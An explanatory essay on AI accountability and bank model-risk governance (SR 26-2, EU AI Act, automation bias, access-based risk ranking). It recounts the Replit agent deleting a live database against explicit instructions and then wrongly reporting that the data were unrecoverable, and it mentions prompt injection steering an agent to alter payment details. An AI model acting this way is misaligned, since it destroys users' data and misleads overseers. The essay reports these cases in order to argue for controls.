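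The replies refute the claim that nobody can answer for a learning system, but they do not remove every gap in blame. If the director took every reasonable step, the harmed customer may have nobody to blame, just as when a well-maintained lift fails. The lender can still owe the customer an explanation and compensation. A new problem would arise if a system were so hard to predict that reasonable steps made little difference to the harm. Accountability would then have to centre on the decision to use the system, because the director would have little control over what followed.

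### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga set out to prove that the gap becomes unavoidable once AI agents are autonomous enough. They describe a group of people and AI agents whose actions affect one another, and they require any fair division of responsibility to satisfy four conditions:

1. A member gets a share only if that member's actions affected the outcome.
2. No share is larger than the probability that the member could have given the outcome in advance.
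3. At least one member gets a share that is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

They measure an agent's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by multiplying two numbers. One is the chance that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. The other is the proportion of its beliefs that cannot be worked out from the supervisor's. The theorem applies only if the group contains a loop of influence that includes both people and AI, such as when an agent adapts to a reviewer's decisions and the reviewer responds to the agent.

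Let N be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and let Λ be the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain joint outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second condition, each member's share is then at most 1 − Λ, so the total is at most N × (1 − Λ). The fourth condition requires a total of 1, which is possible only if:

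Λ ≤ 1 − 1/N

This limit, the paper's "Accountability Horizon", is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. If Λ is 0.7, each member can take at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can take at most 0.9, so at least a tenth belongs to nobody. According to the paper, more audits or records would not help unless they made the agents less autonomous.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions are doubtful. The second gives implausible results even without AI. Suppose two careless drivers collide, and each could have foreseen only a 1% chance of a crash. Each could then bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and at least 98% would belong to nobody. Courts instead ask whether a careful person would have guarded against this kind of harm, and a small chance of a serious accident is often enough. A court can also hold two people fully liable for the same harm, so shares need not add up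 to 100%.

The proof also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga limit how much information a member has about the outcome, and conclude that the member cannot assign it a high probability. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's reasoning can still assign a 90% probability to an outcome that happens nine times in ten.

The most serious problem with applying the model to the Senior Managers Regime is that only members of the loop can share responsibility for the outcomes in question. The model treats the network of people and agents as fixed, so it leaves out the director who bought the agent, set its limits and could switch it off. The regime would hold that director to account. The theorem therefore covers only attempts to divide responsibility among individuals inside a running system. It does not affect Bovens's other approaches, such as holding the organisation or its head to account.

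No real organisation is known to be above the limit. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose the figures for their three examples. A hospital system scored 0.175 and a group of trading agents 0.621, both against a limit of 0.667, while a government office had no loop. The trading agents crossed the limit only after the researchers raised the agents' autonomy. The formulas behaved as expected in tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these tests do not validate the model for real systems.

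The lowest possible limit is 0.5, for a loop of one person and one agent. To exceed it, the agent would have to act, more than half the time, in a way its supervisor would not approve. A lender should switch off such an agent, regardless of what the theorem implies about blame.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Many organisations try to keep control by having a person review the AI's decisions. This works only if the reviewer notices the AI's mistakes, and experiments give little reason to assume that reviewers will. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

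| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the best group was wrong more than half the time. Explanations may not help much either. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that showed what the model had relied on reduced the drop to 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

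Generative models can mislead professionals in a similar way. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. The researchers designed one business problem so that GPT-4, then a leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI solved the problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used AI.

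People also trusted simpler machines too much. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues published an experiment in which students using a flight simulator had to respond to events on their instruments. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed. Students with the aid responded to only 59%, although their instruments showed the same information. Over-reliance is therefore an old weakness of human review, but organisations now depend on such review for many more kinds of decision.

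Review can make results worse. Suppose the refund agent gets 1,000 of its 50,000 yearly decisions wrong. If reviewers catch half of these mistakes but also wrongly overturn 2% of the 49,000 correct decisions, they remove 500 errors and add 980. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The lender should therefore send its staff the cases they judge better than the agent does, such as those involving bereavement, instead of a random sample of all cases.

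### The person left with the blame

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies to credit scoring until December 2027.

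Neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer should catch. The experiments suggest that a company could train its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most of the AI's mistakes. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. He also warned that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies show evidence that the oversight works before they use the system. Article 14 makes more sense if companies read it similarly, as a duty to measure how many mistakes their reviewers catch.

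A reviewer who cannot catch the errors may still take the blame for them. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

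The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona is a good but imperfect example. The car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US investigators found that her inattention was the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

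The Senior Managers Regime offers some protection against this, because it directs the regulator's questions to the person who designed or approved the arrangement. If the lender gives a clerk 20 seconds to approve each refund, the clerk should answer only for what a careful person could notice in that time. The director should answer for the time limit and for knowing how many wrong refunds get through. But a director can also end up in the crumple zone if the supplier controls the model, discloses little about it and accepts no liability. Her best defence is then a record of what she asked the supplier, what the lender tested for itself, and why she thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

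## Matching control to risk

Someone has to judge how large a remaining risk is before a director can call it acceptable. The lender doesn't have the resources to check every system as strictly as its ledger, so it needs a way to rank them. Banks have long ranked their statistical models by risk. US regulators rewrote their guidance on this in April 2026 and left out generative models and agents.

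### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It said that models cause harm when they are wrong, or when people use a sound model for something it does not suit. Its main safeguard was "effective challenge", in which competent people who did not build the model criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed.

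This failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its investment office adopted a new model of how much it might lose on its trades. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look less risky. The new model roughly halved the reported risk, so the traders appeared to be within their limits. They then lost more than $6 billion. The bank had approved the model nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, and its own investigation found some evidence that the model's reviewers had hurried under pressure from the business.

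### How the 2026 guidance ranks a model

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps most of SR 11-7's ideas but puts more emphasis on matching effort to risk. The lender could apply the guidance's main terms to the credit-scoring model as follows, assuming the model decides 500 loans a day averaging £6,000.

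| Term | Meaning | The credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | How easily the model could be wrong, given its assumptions, complexity and data | Considerable, because it assumes that future borrowers will behave like past ones |
| Exposure | How much of the business depends on its output | £3 million of new loans a day |
| Purpose | What the output is for, and how important that is | Deciding who may borrow |
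| Materiality | Exposure and purpose taken together | High |

A model's overall risk depends on both its inherent risk and its materiality. A model that forecasts how many customers will call on Monday could be more complex than the scoring model, but a bad forecast would only make callers wait longer. The lender could classify it as immaterial, keep it on a list, and watch for changes that would make it material, such as managers using its forecasts to decide how many staff to lay off.

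Banks should also assess their models together. If the scoring model and the model that sets credit limits use the same faulty income data, the bank could approve the wrong people and then lend them too much. Separate reviews of the two models might rate each fault as tolerable.

A material model needs thorough validation, which has two main parts in SR 26-2. Reviewers first judge whether the design makes sense. The agencies accept that, for some models, comparing the model with others or using tools that help people interpret it may be more practical than assessing its theory. Reviewers then compare the model's outputs with what happened. Monitoring continues after release because customers and markets change.

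Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions in urgent cases. If a new kind of fraud appeared overnight, the lender could start using an unvalidated fraud model, as long as it told staff about the model's limits and restricted what the model could do. For example, it might let the model flag suspicious applications but not reject them.

SR 26-2 has little legal force. The agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they rely unusually heavily on models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. The hypothetical lender is far below the $30 billion threshold, so it would be following the guidance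 by choice.

### Two of the lender's three systems fall outside

The scope of SR 26-2 is narrower than "models" suggests:

| Kind of system | Example at the lender | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it | Payments ledger | No |
| Statistical models, and AI that is neither generative nor agentic | Credit-scoring model | Yes |
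| Generative and agentic AI | Refund agent | No |

The excluded ledger is still subject to oversight, because US banking agencies have examined banks' software for decades under separate handbooks on matters such as development, operations and security. Regulators never had a single set of rules for all critical systems. They had separate guidance for software and models because checking whether a program follows its rules differs from checking whether an estimate is any good. The OCC even issued guidance specifically on credit-scoring models in 1997 and withdrew it in April 2026. This history supports the AI-specific controls view, and separate guidance for agents would be largely consistent with past practice.

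The line between software and models is not fixed either. In a 2023 statement, the PRA asked UK banks to consider applying parts of their model rules to complex rule-based calculations that strongly affect business decisions, even if those calculations are not models.

The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide which controls it uses for anything the guidance leaves out. Commentators have read this in two ways.

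One reading is that regulators left banks without help where they most needed it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes bankers as having to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. The other reading, in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is that the agencies thought the technology was changing too fast for any fixed framework, not necessarily that governance was irrelevant to these tools.

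The second reading better fits the agencies' stated reason, while the first describes the result more fairly, though it can exaggerate what banks lost. SR 11-7 covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, so it was never clear that it applied to a model that writes letters. Banks that applied it to such models anyway can keep using the same practices.

The exclusion does create an odd boundary. Suppose a bank replaces its credit-scoring model with a generative model that reads each application and estimates the chance of default. The exposure and purpose stay the same, and the inherent risk probably rises. A bank that ranked its systems by risk would tighten its checks on the new model, but SR 26-2 would no longer apply.

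### The request that has not appeared

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents (OCC, 2026). Banks and others could then describe their practices before regulators decided whether to write anything new.

The request had still not appeared in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) by 2 December, more than seven months later. In September, the OCC made a separate request for comments on proposed guidance about managing third parties, a subject that matters to banks that rent their models. It extended the deadline for those comments in November.

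Regulators have also been questioning banks about AI. In June they were doing so in writing and in conversation but had not yet told banks what to do, according to sources in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express). By October they were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Private questioning informs regulators, but it tells other banks nothing.

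There was some reason to hurry, because an OCC report in the spring said that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the report's warning that the industry was still working out how to validate such systems.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) fills part of the gap. The OCC issued this framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. It applies mainly to generative models and agents, because SR 26-2 already covers older kinds of AI. Most of its 16 components are established subjects such as testing, privacy, suppliers and internal audit. The OCC suggests that stricter controls may suit uses where failure or misuse would have worse consequences. It also suggests that banks may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency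 people have given the AI, and by how closely they supervise it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank might weigh, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and the scope of the system's permissions. The last has no counterpart in SR 26-2. The framework sets no expectations or requirements for banks, but it outlines questions examiners might ask, which banks can use to prepare for an exam.

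State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was less worried and argued that examiners already had usable tools (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*). The OCC's framework is closest to Harker's position, since nearly all its headings would suit any important system, but the OCC evidently thought examiners needed help applying the old tools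 to agents.

### Canada, Singapore and the EU

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, included AI in its rules for models. The final version of those rules, Guideline E-23, was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods and allows any kind of output, not only quantitative estimates, so it can cover a generative model that recommends a refund. Federally regulated banks and insurers of every size must rate each model's risk and match their controls to the rating. The rating factors include the model's autonomy, its possible effect on customers and the size of the portfolio.

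The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a third approach. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, separate from the government's framework for agents in business generally. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and agents. A firm would list its uses of AI and assess how material each one is, based on its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, including how much the AI does without people.

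Canada extended its model rules in E-23 and Singapore proposed guidelines for AI, but both ask firms for much the same things: an inventory, a risk ranking, checks that suit the rank, and someone in charge. Whether the rules are written for AI or for models may therefore matter less to a bank than whether they cover its agents. E-23 and the Singapore proposal have an advantage over SR 26-2 in covering agents, though it is too early to know whether either prevents more harm.

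The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. It puts heavy duties on listed "high-risk" uses, such as judging people's creditworthiness and choosing job applicants, and on AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. For a third group, including chatbots, the main duty is to disclose that AI is being used. Other AI faces few or no duties under the Act, except for general-purpose models, which have separate rules.

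The EU's approach corrects a weakness in the American one. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank would naturally take that to mean consequences for itself. A scoring model that wrongly rejected a few hundred seasonal workers would cost the lender little profit, so a lender that looked only at its own losses might rank the model as low-risk. The EU ranks credit scoring as high-risk because a refusal can harm the applicant.

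But classifying systems by use takes little account of what they can access. The lender's refund agent does not judge creditworthiness and does not appear to fit any other high-risk use, so the Act would mainly require it to be identifiable as AI, whether it could open one customer's account or every customer's. The lender would still have to control the agent's access, because EU data protection law, which is not specific to AI, requires security that suits the risk to personal data.

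### £20,000 a day and two million customers

Suppose the lender has grown to two million customers, and its refund agent now pays 500 refunds a day averaging £40. That comes to £20,000 a day, against £3 million in new loans that depend on the credit-scoring model. In SR 26-2's terms, the agent has low exposure and a modest purpose. If every refund in a day were wrong, the lender would lose £20,000 and could probably recover some of it. A manager would reasonably rank the agent near the bottom.

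Now suppose the engineer who connected the agent to the customer database gave it existing credentials because that was quicker than creating new ones. Those credentials also allow changes to customers' payment details (the bank accounts the lender collects repayments from and sends loans to). Nobody intends the agent to change these details, but a mistake or a successful prompt injection could lead it to do so, and its purpose no longer limits the harm it can cause.

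A rough upper limit on the damage is:

harm = the smaller of R and (r × t), multiplied by h

Here R is the number of customers the credentials can reach, r is the number of changes the system can make per hour, t is the number of hours before someone stops it, and h is the cost of correcting one customer's record. If the database accepts 100 changes a second, r is 360,000. If staff take two hours to notice and stop the agent, it could alter 720,000 records. Checking and correcting them at £5 each would cost £3.6 million, as much as the agent normally pays out in 180 days. A thief could do more harm by redirecting new loans to his own accounts.

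Controls can reduce each part of the formula without making the model itself more reliable. If the agent can open only the account of the customer it is dealing with, R falls to one. If ordinary software limited it to 50 changes an hour, the agent would affect 100 customers in the same two hours, at a cost of £500. Better alarms reduce t, and a tested way of restoring old records reduces h.

| Control | If the lender ranks the agent by value | If the lender also ranks it by reach |
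|---|---|---|
| Access | The existing credentials, since they work | Its own credentials, for one customer and one request |
| Payment details | Nobody considers them | The agent cannot change them |
| Testing | Does it pay the right refunds? | Also, can a tester make it change anything else? |
| Monitoring | A monthly report on wrong refunds | An immediate alarm and automatic stop if it touches other records |
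| Recovery | Reclaim wrongful payments | Also rehearse restoring customer records |
| Approval | The customer service manager | Also the head of security, for any new permission |

The second column does not have to cost much more than the first, because once an engineer has removed the unnecessary permission, the agent is a low-risk system and the lender can treat it as one. Leaving the permission in place and trying to make the agent trustworthy enough to have it would be the expensive choice.

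The Mills Review's roles, from operator to observer, describe how much of the work people still do, so they would not reveal that an agent's credentials give it too much access. An agent that needs a clerk's approval for every refund could still be able to alter two million records without any approval.

### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no more changes without permission. On the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

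Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The damage was small because the data were recoverable, but the case is useful evidence about controls. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but nothing outside the agent enforced it. The agent's job was to write code, but the risk it posed depended on what its credentials allowed. Replit's remedy was to separate development from live systems, which software companies had done for decades to protect live systems from their own engineers.

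In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts other companies' code, deleted data from the wrong server while trying to fix a database problem late at night. GitLab lost about six hours of changes because several of its backup methods had failed without anyone noticing. The engineer had the power to delete a live database in the course of routine work. A ranking by reach, or how much a person or system can affect, would put both the engineer and an AI agent with the same power near the top.

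### The same test for clerks and service accounts

Companies often underestimate the risk from junior staff in the same way. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support workers, who held junior jobs but could look up a great many customers. The workers copied data on almost 70,000 customers, which the criminals used to trick customers into sending them money. Coinbase estimated the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

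Service accounts used by software can be worse because nobody sees them being used. In 2019 an intruder got into the bank Capital One through a misconfigured firewall in its cloud system. The firewall was meant to filter web traffic, but its credentials also gave access to stored files. The intruder used them to copy data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, and the OCC later fined the bank $80 million. No AI was involved, but a bank that ranked the firewall by its purpose alone would have missed the danger posed by its access to those files.

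Security specialists already had a way to catch this. In 2004 NIST told US federal agencies to classify their systems by the harm that would follow if someone wrongly disclosed, altered or blocked the information in them. On that test, a program that can alter the whole customer database is about as sensitive as the database. Bank model guidance instead ranks models by the importance of their estimates, which makes sense when a model only gives people a number to act on. An agent both makes judgements and holds credentials, so the lender needs to apply both tests and use the higher result. This changes how the lender measures risk, but the principle of proportionate control stays the same.

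Reach alone is a poor measure of risk. The credit-scoring model can't change any records, but it determines who may borrow. A chatbot with no access to anything could still give a customer ruinous advice about bankruptcy. Reach also doesn't account for how likely the harm is. The lender's backup program can read all of the lender's records, but it follows the same fixed steps each night and takes no requests from strangers. The refund agent reads messages from anyone, so it would need tighter limits than the backup program if both had access to all two million accounts.

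A system's documented permissions may not show its full reach, because one program can often act through another. A direct way to check is to give a tester the agent's credentials, without the agent, and see what the tester can do. The lender should repeat this test whenever the agent gets a new tool or permission. If the lender lets the agent update addresses next year, refunds will still average £40, and a manager who watches only their value will see no reason to check the agent's reach again.
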